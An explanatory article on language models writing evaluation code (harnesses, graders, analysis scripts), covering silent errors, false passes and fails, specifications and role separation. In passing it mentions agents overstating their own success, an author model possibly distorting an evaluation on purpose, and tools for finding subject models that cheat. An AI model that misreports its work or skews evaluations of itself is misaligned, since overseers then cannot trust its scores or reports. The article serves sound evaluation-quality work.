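# Writing evaluation code and analysis scripts with language models, and verifying the result

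## How an evaluation produces a number, and which parts models now write

To evaluate an AI system, a program gives it a set of tasks, compares its output with some standard of correctness, and reports a score, most often the percentage of tasks the system got right. Companies use these scores to choose between models and to decide whether a new one is ready for release. Government testers use them to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities. Each score depends on several pieces of code, and until recently people wrote nearly all of this code by hand. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, now draft much of it, including code that tests other language models. Their drafts usually run, but a program can run to the end and still report a wrong percentage, and the error is hard to spot from the number alone.

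### From the task file to the score

The running example from here on is an invented evaluation that tests how well a language model reads numbers from business documents. It has 120 documents and five questions on each, or 600 questions in all, and every answer is a number. The *subject model* takes the test, and the *author model* wrote the evaluation's code. The two may be the same model or closely related models from the same company.

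For example, the third question on document 17, a company's annual report, asks for net debt in millions of euros, and the task file gives 412.5 as the correct answer. Producing a score starts with the *evaluation harness*, the code that gives tasks to the subject model, runs it, records what it does and collects the scores. For this question, the harness reads the task file, joins the question to the text of the report, sends both to the subject model and saves the reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineering teams, calls one attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of an attempt a transcript. Because a model's output varies from run to run, many harnesses run several trials of each task; this example has one per question. The same guide distinguishes the evaluation harness from the agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act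 over many steps. Engineers often call either one a "harness", but here the word always means the evaluation harness.

Suppose the subject model works through the balance sheet in three sentences and ends with "Answer: 412.5 million". The *grader* is the part of the code that determines whether this answer counts as correct. It extracts the answer, for instance by searching for "Answer:" and reading the number after it, then compares that number with the one in the task file and records 1 or 0. Someone has to decide how close the two numbers must be. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the first score was 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the file had "96.124991…", and also found ambiguous task descriptions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive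 agent harness, the score was 95%. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so it is unknown how much of the 53-point increase came from fixing the grader.

A rule is enough to compare numbers, but for answers in free prose, evaluators commonly use a *judge model*, a language model that receives the question, the answer and some criteria, and returns a verdict. The code then has to find the verdict in the judge model's reply, which can fail just as finding the answer in the subject model's reply can. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs, treats the two failures differently. According to the institute's *Scoring Policy*, part of Inspect's documentation, a subject model's reply without the required answer pattern counts as incorrect and stays in the average, whereas an unreadable verdict from the judge model yields no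 score and the question drops out of the average. The reasoning is that the first is a failure of the subject model and the second is a failure of the measurement.

The *analysis script* comes last and turns graded results into averages, intervals, comparisons and figures. In the example, the grader has marked 390 answers correct, so the script divides 390 by 600 and reports 65.0%. It also computes an interval, a range that shows how much the score might have differed with other questions of the same kind. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* answers is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 600, that gives 65.0% plus or minus 3.8 points, or 61.2% to 68.8%. The formula assumes that the 600 answers are independent. But there are five questions per document, and a subject model that misreads one balance sheet may well miss several of its questions. A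 script that allows for this groups the answers by document and will usually report a wider interval.

Frameworks such as Inspect supply many of these parts ready-made. Each new evaluation still needs its own code to load the documents, word the prompt, extract and compare the answers, and compute the statistics. Little of this code is difficult to write, but nearly every line involves a decision that affects the score.

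### Thirty crashed runs

Suppose 30 of the 600 runs crashed because a connection dropped or a document was too long for the subject model. The other 570 gave 390 correct answers and 180 wrong ones. Before the code was written, the team wrote a *specification*, a statement of what the code must compute. Under it, a crashed run counts as a failure, so the right score is 390/600, or 65.0%.

Suppose the author model wrote an analysis script that stores each crashed run as a missing value and then takes the mean of the column. Pandas, the Python library that most such scripts use for tables, skips missing values by default when it computes a mean, so the script divides 390 by 570 and reports 68.4%. The chart looks normal. This is a *silent error*, meaning a wrong result from code that ran to the end without any warning.

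The error is 3.4 percentage points. The wrong score lies inside the interval around the right one, so a reader who knows the field has no reason to suspect it. But a competing model with 402 correct answers and no crashes, a score of 67.0%, would lose a comparison it should win.

A careful programmer can also arrive at 68.4%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* explains that Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default, but a team with an unreliable connection can set it to tolerate errors in, say, up to 10% of the questions. Thirty crashes in 600 questions is 5%, so the run continues, the crashed questions receive no score, and the accuracy is 390/570. A different setting makes the grader score whatever the subject model had produced before the crash. If the grader marks each of those fragments wrong, the result is 65.0% again. If the grader itself fails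 on an empty reply, that question again receives no score. Thinking Machines' documentation page *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalError* describes the opposite default, in which the code catches each error, records a zero for that example and continues. The same 600 runs could therefore produce either figure, depending on the framework and its settings, without any bug in the code. The choice is a fault only if it disagrees with the specification or if no specification covers crashes.

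Inspect prints a warning that some questions failed, so someone watching the terminal may notice the problem, but a script that analyzes the saved results later gives no such warning unless its author added one.

Rerunning crashed questions is another common remedy, and it can also shift the score. The UK AI Security Institute warns that if errors occur only on certain kinds of input, those inputs get extra attempts and so a better chance of success. It advises comparing retried and unretried questions afterwards. Repeated trials can also hide missing scores. If the harness runs a question twice and one trial is correct but the other has no score, Inspect's default average gives the question full marks. According to the institute, the summary then counts the question as scored, although the missing score remains visible in the record of the individual trial.

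Both scripts run, but only the one that reports 65.0% meets its specification. Even code that meets its specification can measure the wrong thing. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the solution the designers had in mind. The grader worked as specified, but the designers had defined success too narrowly. Checking code doesn't correct a narrow definition of success, but it sometimes reveals a bad specification. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, discovered that several of its tasks told the model being tested to reach a stated score, while the grading required it to exceed that score. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instructions lost marks. Anyone who compares the task text with the grader's code can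 see the mismatch.

### What models write, and why teams use them

Language models now routinely write code at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers the company's whole codebase and does not separate out evaluations, but other accounts show models working on each stage of the evaluation pipeline.

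In Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations built on Inspect, coding agents follow standing instructions in *AGENTS.md* to repair and review evaluations, fix failing tests and help draft reports of results. Inspect Evals' *Ensure Test Coverage* tells an agent to list every function that needs a test and write the missing tests. Agents also write log scanners, short programs that search transcripts for problems such as a run that failed because of a network fault or a correct answer that the grader rejected for its format. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has built AI-based tools to find transcripts in which a subject model cheated. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of Claude Opus 4.6's documentation, points out that Anthropic used the model to debug the infrastructure that evaluated it.

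A single request can cover the whole pipeline. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a researcher who wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn than its predecessors. The model devised several simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies from users, and progress on the task. It ran the rules over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and the agent got more done per turn. One model therefore wrote the grader and the analysis script and interpreted the result. OpenAI gives no error rate for the rules. Text-matching can easily count "great, it broke again" as praise, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on checking the rules' accuracy, and OpenAI does not describe such a check.

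The most obvious reason to use models is speed, but the size of the gain is hard to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A judge model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR divided that by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. METR treats it as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people give agents many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. The judge model's estimates are also uncertain, because METR compared them with only 34 human estimates and they typically differed by a factor of two or three, with most of the errors being too high.

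METR measured the time spent by adding up ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message to the agent. Twenty minutes of reading through a finished grader without typing could therefore count as zero. Such reading is a large part of the job when code can be wrong without showing an error, so a ratio that omits it overstates the time saved.

Counting lines of code has a similar flaw. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR that some colleagues disagree with, tried to convert the figure into research output. In the simplest version of the calculation, research output grows by a factor of *M* to the power β, where *M* is the growth factor in code output and β is the share of a researcher's time that went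 on coding before AI. This assumes that AI speeds up nothing else. If half the time went on coding, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The figure would be lower if the code were wordier or of little use. Even on Kwa's estimate, the volume of code has grown much faster than the research it supports, and somebody ought to check all of that code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

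People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Kwa recounts a METR experiment with early-2025 tools in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far more capable, so that slowdown is weak evidence of how they affect speed now, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to discount self-reports.

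Models speed up evaluation work and, perhaps more interestingly, let teams do things that few would have spent the time on before. An agent can write dozens of tests for a grader that would otherwise have had two or three. More people can write evaluation tasks, and Anthropic encourages product managers and sales staff, who know what a good answer looks like, to contribute them with Claude Code's help. Teams can also compute a result twice. Kwa lists redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check among the things that METR's staff now do and would not have done by hand. Kwa classes this as barely useful code, which may be fair for most projects. In the example, though, a second script written from the specification, with crashed runs counted as failures, would have returned 65.0% compared with the first script's 68.4%, and the team would have known before publication that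 one of the two was wrong.

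## The errors to expect in model-written evaluation code

The 68.4% in the example came from one default setting in a short script. Few people have published counts of such errors in model-written evaluation code. The best measurements come from a similar task, in which models write programs to answer questions from tables of data. Analysis scripts do the same kind of work, so this section covers those measurements first, then the evidence on graders and harnesses.

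### Programs that run and return the wrong statistic

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often a model writes code that gets the right figure from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The 30 tasks covered seven datasets and ranged from looking up one value to ranking countries or computing the gap between female and male unemployment. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a Python program for each task three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs in total. An answer counted as exactly correct only if the program ran, printed valid output, and had the right dataset, filters, shape (one number, a series or a ranking), values and unit. Necula computed the correct answers from saved copies of the datasets and confirmed that the live data still matched.

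In the simplest condition, the model received the task, the name of the dataset and the required output format. A second condition added a metadata card listing the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. The remaining two kept the card and allowed up to three attempts if a program failed visibly, meaning that a safety checker rejected it, it crashed, or its output was malformed. One of these showed the model the error messages before it tried again, while the other repeated the original request without mentioning the failure.

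| What the model received | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, one attempt | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 46 of 71 (64.8%) |
| Task and metadata, one attempt | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 (51.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| Task and metadata, up to three attempts with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
| Task and metadata, up to three attempts without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 18 of 87 (20.7%) |

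Without the card, nearly two thirds of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. The usual cause was a wrong filter, which accounted for 39 of the 90 runs. The card cut that to four. Eurostat labels its categories with codes, and a program that uses the wrong code can still return a plausible number. An author model that has seen only the column names of a results file can make a similar mistake. In the document example, a plausible filter that keeps runs with the status "completed" drops the 30 crashed runs and produces 68.4% again.

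Error messages helped no more than a plain retry. Of the 20 runs that needed another attempt with messages, 14 ended up exactly correct, compared with 10 of 15 without messages. The failures were mostly slips that a fresh attempt tends not to repeat. In the condition with metadata and a single attempt, for instance, 15 of the 21 failed programs had imported a Python module that the safety checker prohibited. The messages also described only what had stopped the program, not whether its answer made sense. With 90 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −12.2 to +13.3 points. Necula did not test richer feedback, such as a failed comparison with a known answer.

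Retrying only slightly reduced the number of silent errors, from 23 with one attempt and the metadata card to 21 or 18 with three attempts. The percentage fell mainly because more programs ran. A retry began only after a visible failure, so a program that printed a plausible wrong number on its first attempt was not retried. Coding agents commonly work this way, running their code and repairing it until the errors stop. On this evidence, that loop replaces crashes with mostly correct answers but does not fix answers that were already wrong.

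### When the specification leaves out the answer format

Once the model had the metadata, most of its remaining silent errors were wrong shapes and wrong units. Some apparent errors of this kind are the evaluator's fault. An *output contract* is the part of the specification that sets the exact form an answer must take, such as its units, keys and rounding. Necula first ran the benchmark with an incomplete output contract, which left out which key to use for the countries in a ranking and whether to give units as Eurostat codes or in words. The model wrote "geo" as the key and "CP_MEUR" as the unit, but the scoring code accepted only "code" and "million euro". Correct answers graded as wrong in this way are called *false fails*.

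Necula completed the contract and reran the benchmark the next day with the same model, tasks and scoring code. The condition with error messages rose from 48 to 69 correct answers out of 90, so the incomplete contract had understated its accuracy by 23.4 percentage points. The two runs also differed in day and task order, but rescoring the original answers avoids those differences. When Necula did this and accepted any key for the ranking, 74.4% were correct, so nearly all of the gap came from how the answers were written down.

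The gap also changed a conclusion. The gain from retries with error messages over a single attempt was not statistically significant under the incomplete contract (*p* = 0.22 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), but it was under the complete one (*p* = 0.0013). The evidence for retries would have looked weak because of a key name that the model had no way to know.

A missing function name had an even larger effect in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026), which studies how the choice of scorer affects measured progress. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the tests called each function by a name that the study's prompts did not give. A small Qwen model solved 12.5% of the problems in at least one of 128 attempts without the name in the prompt, and 79.4% with it.

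Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found a gap of this kind in a benchmark in which agents rebuild engineering and business software. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. The models' agreement was a useful warning, but agreement is not proof, because separately written programs can share a mistake, as they did with patient cohorts in a study of clinical data.

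### Filters, joins and definitions

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider count of silent errors, based on the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that writes and runs code to analyse collections of data files. DS-STAR checks its plan repeatedly as it works, but over 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, 580 runs scored zero. Of those, 405 (69.8%, or 38% of all tasks) delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it does not count silent errors in partly right answers.

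Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors into five categories:

- wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong file, period or group
- wrong transformation, for instance a faulty join or reshaping of a table
- wrong calculation
- wrong output
- fabricated or unsupported data

In one task, the agent had to show two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the two five-row tables without specifying which rows matched, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, the agent used an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables, and this dropped one year of data without a warning.

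Both mistakes are easy to make in an analysis script. In the document example, a script that joins the subject model's replies to the correct answers by document number alone pairs each of a document's five replies with all five of its answers, producing 3,000 rows instead of 600. Most of those rows compare a reply with the answer to a different question, so the score drops sharply and somebody will probably investigate. An inner join on both document and question matches replies to the right answers, but if the crashed runs left no row in the table of replies, it leaves them out and returns 570 rows and the same 68.4% as before.

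To catch such errors while the agent works, Yan and colleagues built a runtime, a layer of software between the agent and the data. The agent submits each step as a structured operation that names its input tables and its result, and the runtime checks the step against its records of those tables. If the records show that a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the real values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, the runtime allows the filter, since the value might occur further down. If the agent joins two multi-row tables without a pairing condition, the runtime returns a request to state one or confirm that every combination is intended.

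On the same 1,054 tasks, silent errors fell from 405 to 289, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. Wrong transformations dropped from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, but wrong scope or selection dropped only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect that a join has multiplied the rows, but it cannot determine from a table whether the person asking wanted this year's accounts or last year's.

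The checks accounted for only part of the improvement, because the new system also had a stage that searched the files for relevant evidence before the analysis began. There were 377 silent errors with the checks switched off and 409 with the evidence stage switched off, so information about the data mattered at least as much as checking the code. This is consistent with the effect of Necula's metadata card. Yan and colleagues both designed the runtime and classified the errors, which is a reason for some caution about the split between categories.

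Ordinary programming slips seem to be a small part of the problem. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) used a judge model to label errors made by agents that answered questions about time series by writing Python. The judge labelled about 4% of answers as having coding mistakes that affected the result, 24% as using an unsuitable method or threshold, and 33% as misreading the computed result. An answer could have several labels. A reviewer who looks only for bugs would miss most of these errors. The judge agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, but on only 36 examples, and the agents used older open models, so the rough ordering is more reliable than the percentages.

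### Graders that read a crash as an answer

*Using Claude Code, May 2026* (okuvshynov, 2026), a developer's notes, describes a faulty scorer written by Claude Code running Opus 4.7. The scorer was for a benchmark of validators, programs that determine whether a file is valid JSON, TOML or a similar format. It first treated any non-zero exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, as a verdict that the file was invalid. But a validator that crashes or runs out of time also returns a non-zero code, so validators earned a point whenever they crashed on a file that really was invalid.

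The developer then asked for validators to print their verdict. Claude Code made the change but stopped checking the exit code, so a validator could print an answer, crash, and still get credit. The developer remarks that a good engineer should catch this. Each version of the scorer ran without reporting an error.

Later, two submissions scored −1 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1, which means that every answer counted as wrong. Claude wrongly concluded that the labels "valid" and "invalid" must be swapped, which would also produce −1. In fact, the submissions had timed out, and the scorer marked each timeout as a wrong answer. The developer found this by inspecting the case and having Claude reproduce it. These are one person's notes and give no error rate, but they show why a model's explanation of an odd score needs to be checked with a rerun, especially because agents often overstate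 their own success.

### Too strict or too lenient

In larger tests, model-written graders are usually more likely to reject valid work than to accept invalid work. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 agent tasks, and ran each grader on hidden examples of valid and invalid work. Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected, depending on the model) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted). The graders written by GPT-6-astra, which had the best combined score, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions.

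Graders that rejected everything produced most of these false fails, between 88% and 96% in the detailed records for nine models. One such grader had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup, so it failed every valid solution that used it. Another identified office products by keyword, but its keywords didn't cover headphones. A grader like this makes the subject model look incapable, and a team that expected a hard task may well believe the score.

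The models could test their graders before submitting them, but their tests often contained the same mistaken assumption as the grader. Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty graders closely. For eight, the model had tested only the kinds of solution its grader already allowed. For the other eight, no correct solution had passed in the model's tests. The 16 were chosen to explain known failures, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is.

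*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also found that generated graders mostly reject correct work. Even the graders from its improved system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The two studies share several authors, so their findings are not fully independent. Some graders made the opposite error. One checked only that a scientific program had the right interface, and accepted a placeholder that returned the centre of a plate whatever the data. Another accepted a customer-service run in which the database recorded no identity check, because the conversation contained a date of birth.

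Zhang and colleagues report that graders in established benchmarks tend to be too lenient. Lenient graders produce *false passes*, which are wrong answers graded as right. Yin and colleagues discarded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the code that read the test output counted skipped tests as passed. In another task, a browser that failed to start counted as proof that a web page was safe.

Fetanat found four faults in the scorer for the study's own programming tasks, all of which could only raise scores. One set of tests was in a function that was never called. Another was stored as text and never executed. Six analysis scripts counted a program as fully correct if it passed more than half of its tests, and a submitted program could return an object that compared as equal to anything. Fetanat discovered these faults after writing a first analysis, and withdrew the affected results and three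 models trained on the faulty scores. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), an audit of quantum-programming benchmarks, also reports tests that never execute, and imports in the reference code that block valid answers.

Liu and colleagues logged 28 faults in their graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The ratio may partly reflect what people notice, since a strong model failing an easy task attracts more attention than a weak model passing. In all but one of the 28 cases, they had at first blamed the model under test. In one serious false pass, a 134-line program received full marks for simulating fluid flow although it did no simulation. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error measure as zero, and the grader accepted that figure.

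Their harness also had a silent error. It wrote the limit on a model's output length into a field that one provider accepted and ignored, so the early runs had no limit. Liu and colleagues used an AI coding assistant throughout the project but do not say which parts it wrote, and Fetanat does not say who or what wrote the faulty scorer. Both cases are therefore evidence about faults in evaluation code in general.

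### How far the rates carry over

None of these percentages is a forecast for a particular team's evaluation. Most of them concern data analysis in general, and the tasks come from benchmarks, which are designed to separate good systems from bad ones. The results also depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks. When given metadata and error messages, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 90% of Necula's simple lookups correctly but 73% of the tasks that needed a transformation or a ranking. On DABStep, one of the three benchmarks in the *Fail Loudly* audit, DS-STAR solved 86% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, and more than four fifths of the tasks were hard. Dividing 390 by 600 is closer to the easy tasks, while joining several result files, handling retries and computing clustered intervals are closer to the hard ones.

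Several of the models are also no longer the strongest, or never were. Yan and colleagues ran their main experiments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in the software tests of Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse than two other Anthropic models. Better models will probably make fewer errors, but it is hard to say how many fewer, because the software around the model matters too. Zhang and colleagues ran the same model in seven coding agents and found that agreement between generated and official graders on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The kinds of error are a better guide than the rates, since similar kinds appear with different models, tasks and authors.

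### Errors by stage

The table groups these errors by the part of the evaluation where they usually occur. An *audit sample* is a random selection of graded items that people check by hand. An *independent re-derivation* is a second computation of the result from the specification and raw data, done without looking at the first code. The last column is a judgment based on how each error behaves, since the studies above did not compare these checks.

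| Stage | Error | Symptom | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Swallowed exception: the code catches an error and continues with a default value | No reported failures, but empty or identical replies | Make a run crash on purpose and see whether the report counts it |
| Harness | Placeholder data stands in for a file that did not load | Repeated or oddly round values; the same text for several documents | Trace a few random rows back to the raw files |
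| Harness | A setting has no effect, like the output limit in the study by Liu and colleagues | Transcripts that exceed the limit | Compare the requested settings with the transcripts |
| Grader | The output contract omits a key, unit or name | Many failed answers that share one form | Read an audit sample of failed answers |
| Grader | An unjustified condition rejects all valid answers | A score of zero on a whole group of questions | Grade the reference answer and valid variants of it |
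| Grader | Tests never run, or skipped tests count as passes | High scores, even for weak models | Submit empty and deliberately wrong answers |
| Grader | A crash or timeout counts as a verdict, as in the scorer that okuvshynov describes | Extreme scores, or credit for broken submissions | Submit something that crashes and something that never ends |
| Grader | Boundary inequality: "less than" where the specification has "at most" | Wrong verdicts only at the exact limit | Test values just below, at and just above the limit |
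| Grader | Unit mix-up | Answers wrong by a factor of 100 or 1,000 | Grade one quantity written in several units |
| Analysis | Wrong filter | A denominator that differs from the planned number | Compare row counts with the specification; independent re-derivation |
| Analysis | Bad join | Rows multiply or vanish | Count rows before and after every join |
| Analysis | Wrong unit of analysis | Intervals that are too narrow | Run the script on simulated data with known clustering |
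| Analysis | Unsuitable method or definition | Often none | Independent re-derivation; review by someone who knows the subject |

A swallowed exception and a placeholder often occur together. If the example's grader returns 0 whenever it cannot find a number in a reply, it will mark the reply wrong for most questions, as the specification requires. But if a question asks for the bank loans of a company that has none, the correct answer is 0, and the grader will mark an unreadable reply correct.

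Boundary errors can affect more answers than expected. If the specification accepts answers within 0.5 million of document 17's net debt of 412.5 million euros, a subject model that rounds to 413 is exactly at the limit. The code passes this answer if it tests for "at most 0.5" and fails it if it tests for "less than 0.5". The same happens whenever the correct figure ends in .5 and the model rounds it to a whole number. In three of Liu and colleagues' criteria, the boundary was a 90% pass rate, so a circuit-design program with 12 correct designs out of 13 received full marks, although the grader had proved the thirteenth wrong.

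Unit errors are easy to miss because a number can look right in either unit. The annual report may state its figures in thousands, so a subject model's reply of "412,500" could be the correct amount. A grader that compares bare numbers will still fail it if the reference answer is in millions. Whether it should fail depends on the output contract, which has to say that answers are in millions, and the prompt has to tell the subject model this.

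The wrong unit of analysis makes an interval too narrow, as ignoring the shared documents would in the example. Necula's study has 90 runs per condition but only 30 different tasks, each run three times. The interval for the condition with error messages, 67.0% to 84.2%, treats the 90 runs as independent. If the three runs of a task always agreed, the 90 runs would carry no more information than 30, and the interval should be about √3 (1.7) times as wide. Necula therefore also computed intervals for the differences between conditions by resampling whole tasks. An author model asked only for "a 95% interval" may well apply the textbook formula to all the rows, and the output will look normal.

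## Specifying the code and dividing the work

Many of the errors above came from a wrong idea of what the code should compute, not from bad programming. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions that found a similar pattern. Of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted, 26.95% involved a plausible but wrong reading of the request and 17.82% involved faulty code. A written specification leaves less room for such misreadings and guards against faults like Necula's incomplete output contract, which lowered measured accuracy by 23.4 points.

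### A specification for the 600 questions

The specification should define the quantity to estimate, which items count, what happens to runs without a usable answer, and the output contract. It also needs ten or so cases that a person has worked out by hand. For the document example, the rules could read as follows:

1. The score is the number of correct answers divided by 600, as a percentage with one decimal. Every question has equal weight, and the subject model gets one attempt at each.
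2. All 600 questions in the task file count. The file contains only documents of at least 2 and at most 200 pages. Nobody removes a question after seeing results.
3. A crashed run counts as incorrect, and the harness does not rerun it. A run that takes more than 10 minutes counts as crashed; one that takes exactly 10 minutes does not.
4. A subject model that declines to answer should write "Answer: none". This counts as incorrect, and so does a reply without a readable answer.
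5. Any other answer is a line with "Answer:" and a number in the unit that the question names. The number may have a minus sign, a decimal point and commas between thousands, and words from the unit, such as "million", may follow it. If there are several such lines, the last one counts. The prompt gives the subject model rules 4 and 5.
6. An answer is correct if it differs from the reference answer by at most the tolerance in the task file. The grader uses decimal arithmetic and does not round first.
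7. The analysis script prints how many runs were correct, incorrect, declined, unreadable and crashed, with each run in one group only. It stops with an error if the groups do not add up to 600. Its 95% interval treats documents, not questions, as the independent units.

Rule 3 is debatable, since a dropped connection is hardly the subject model's fault. But leaving out crashed runs is sound only if they resemble the rest, and they probably don't if long documents cause the crashes. Anthropic had a similar problem when it used a model to scan its training environments for incentives toward power-seeking. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, and people then checked that these did not look more worrying than the others. The counts in rule 7 let readers judge how much the crashes could change the score. With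 390 correct answers and 30 crashes, the score would be 65.0% if the subject model had got all 30 wrong and 70.0% if it had got all 30 right.

The hand-worked cases supply the *expected answers*, the results that tests compare with the code's output. Software testers call an expected answer an oracle. An expected answer differs from the reference answer in the task file. For example, for a reply of "413.01" to the net debt question, the reference answer is 412.5 and the expected answer is a grade of 0.

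| Output of the subject model | Reference answer and tolerance | Expected grade | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: 412.5 million" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 1 | An ordinary correct answer |
| "Answer: 413" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 1 | Exactly on the upper limit |
| "Answer: 412" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 1 | Exactly on the lower limit |
| "Answer: 413.01" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 0 | Just outside the limit |
| "Answer: 412,500" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 0 | Thousands instead of millions |
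| "Answer: -412.5" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 0 | Wrong sign |
| "Answer: 398", later "Answer: 412.5" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 1 | The last answer counts |
| "Net debt is 412.5 million." | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 0 | No answer line |
| "Answer: none" | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 0 | The subject model declines |
| Nothing, because the run crashed | 412.5 ± 0.5 | 0 | A crash |
| "I found no such figure." | 0 ± 0 | 0 | An unreadable reply is not a zero |
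| "Answer: 0.8" | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 1 | Decimal arithmetic |

The last row matters because Python's ordinary arithmetic gives 0.8 − 0.7 as 0.10000000000000009. A grader that relies on it rejects an answer that is exactly on the limit.

A thirteenth case tests the analysis script. The subject model gets one of three questions right and one wrong, and the run for the third crashes. The script should report a score of 33.3%, but it will report 50.0% if it skips missing values.

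### Two sentences that each permit two programs

A looser specification might contain the sentence "Accept answers within 1%." The person who wrote it may have meant 1% of the reference answer:

```python
correct = abs(answer - reference) <= 0.01 * abs(reference)
```

But some questions ask for a percentage, such as a company's operating margin, and a programmer could reasonably take 1% to mean one percentage point:

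```python
correct = abs(answer - reference) <= 1
```

If the true margin is 20% and the subject model answers 20.5%, the relative rule rejects the answer, because it accepts only 19.8% to 20.2%. The percentage-point rule accepts it.

"If a run fails, run it again" has a larger effect. An engineer who thinks of a failure as a crash writes:

```python
if run.crashed:
    rerun(run)
```

Someone who has just been reading about pass rates may write:

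```python
if run.crashed or run.grade == 0:
    rerun(run)
```

The longer condition gives the subject model another attempt at every question it gets wrong. Suppose 20 of the 30 crashed runs succeed when rerun. The shorter program then reports 410/600, or 68.3%. If the model also gets one in five of the 180 wrong answers right on another attempt, the longer program reports 446/600, or 74.3%. A reviewer who read the sentence the same way as the program's author would find either program reasonable.

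An easy way to find gaps in the specification is to have the model that will write the code first list every decision the specification leaves open. Another model can grade the hand-worked cases from the rules alone, without seeing the expected grades. If its grades differ from the expected ones, the specification probably has a gap or the hand-worked answer is wrong. These checks won't find every gap, because both models may make the same guess. When a gap turns up later, the team should amend the specification and record the date and the reason, preferably before anyone knows how the amendment changes the score.

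### Which jobs one model may combine

The table shows one division of the work that is practical for a small team.

| Job | Who does it | What the author model may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person who will answer for the result | Questions about gaps, and draft wording |
| Reference answers | People who have read the documents | A first draft for people to check, unless it is also the subject model |
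| Harness, grader and analysis script | The author model | All of the code |
| Expected answers | A person, before the code exists | More inputs to try, without their expected grades |
| Official test runs | A server outside the author model's session | Trial runs of its own |
| Review | A person and a different model | An explanation of the code |

One model can write the harness, the grader and the analysis script, but somebody else should supply the expected answers, because these can then expose a mistake shared by all three. In the study by Yin and colleagues, models that tested their own graders often built the grader's mistaken assumption into the tests.

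The subject model should preferably not be the author model either. If a model that usually writes amounts as "€412.5m" also writes the grader, the grader may well accept that format but not "EUR 412.5 million", which a competing model usually uses. The comparison would then favour the author model by accident. An author model could in principle also distort an evaluation on purpose, and separating the roles limits how much any one model can change unnoticed.

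METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgments, so that the outcome does not depend on one model's blind spots. Models from the same company provide less protection because similar training can give them similar blind spots. A person working alone can still keep the most important separation, between specifying the code and writing it, by writing down the rules and expected answers before opening a coding agent.

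### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluation

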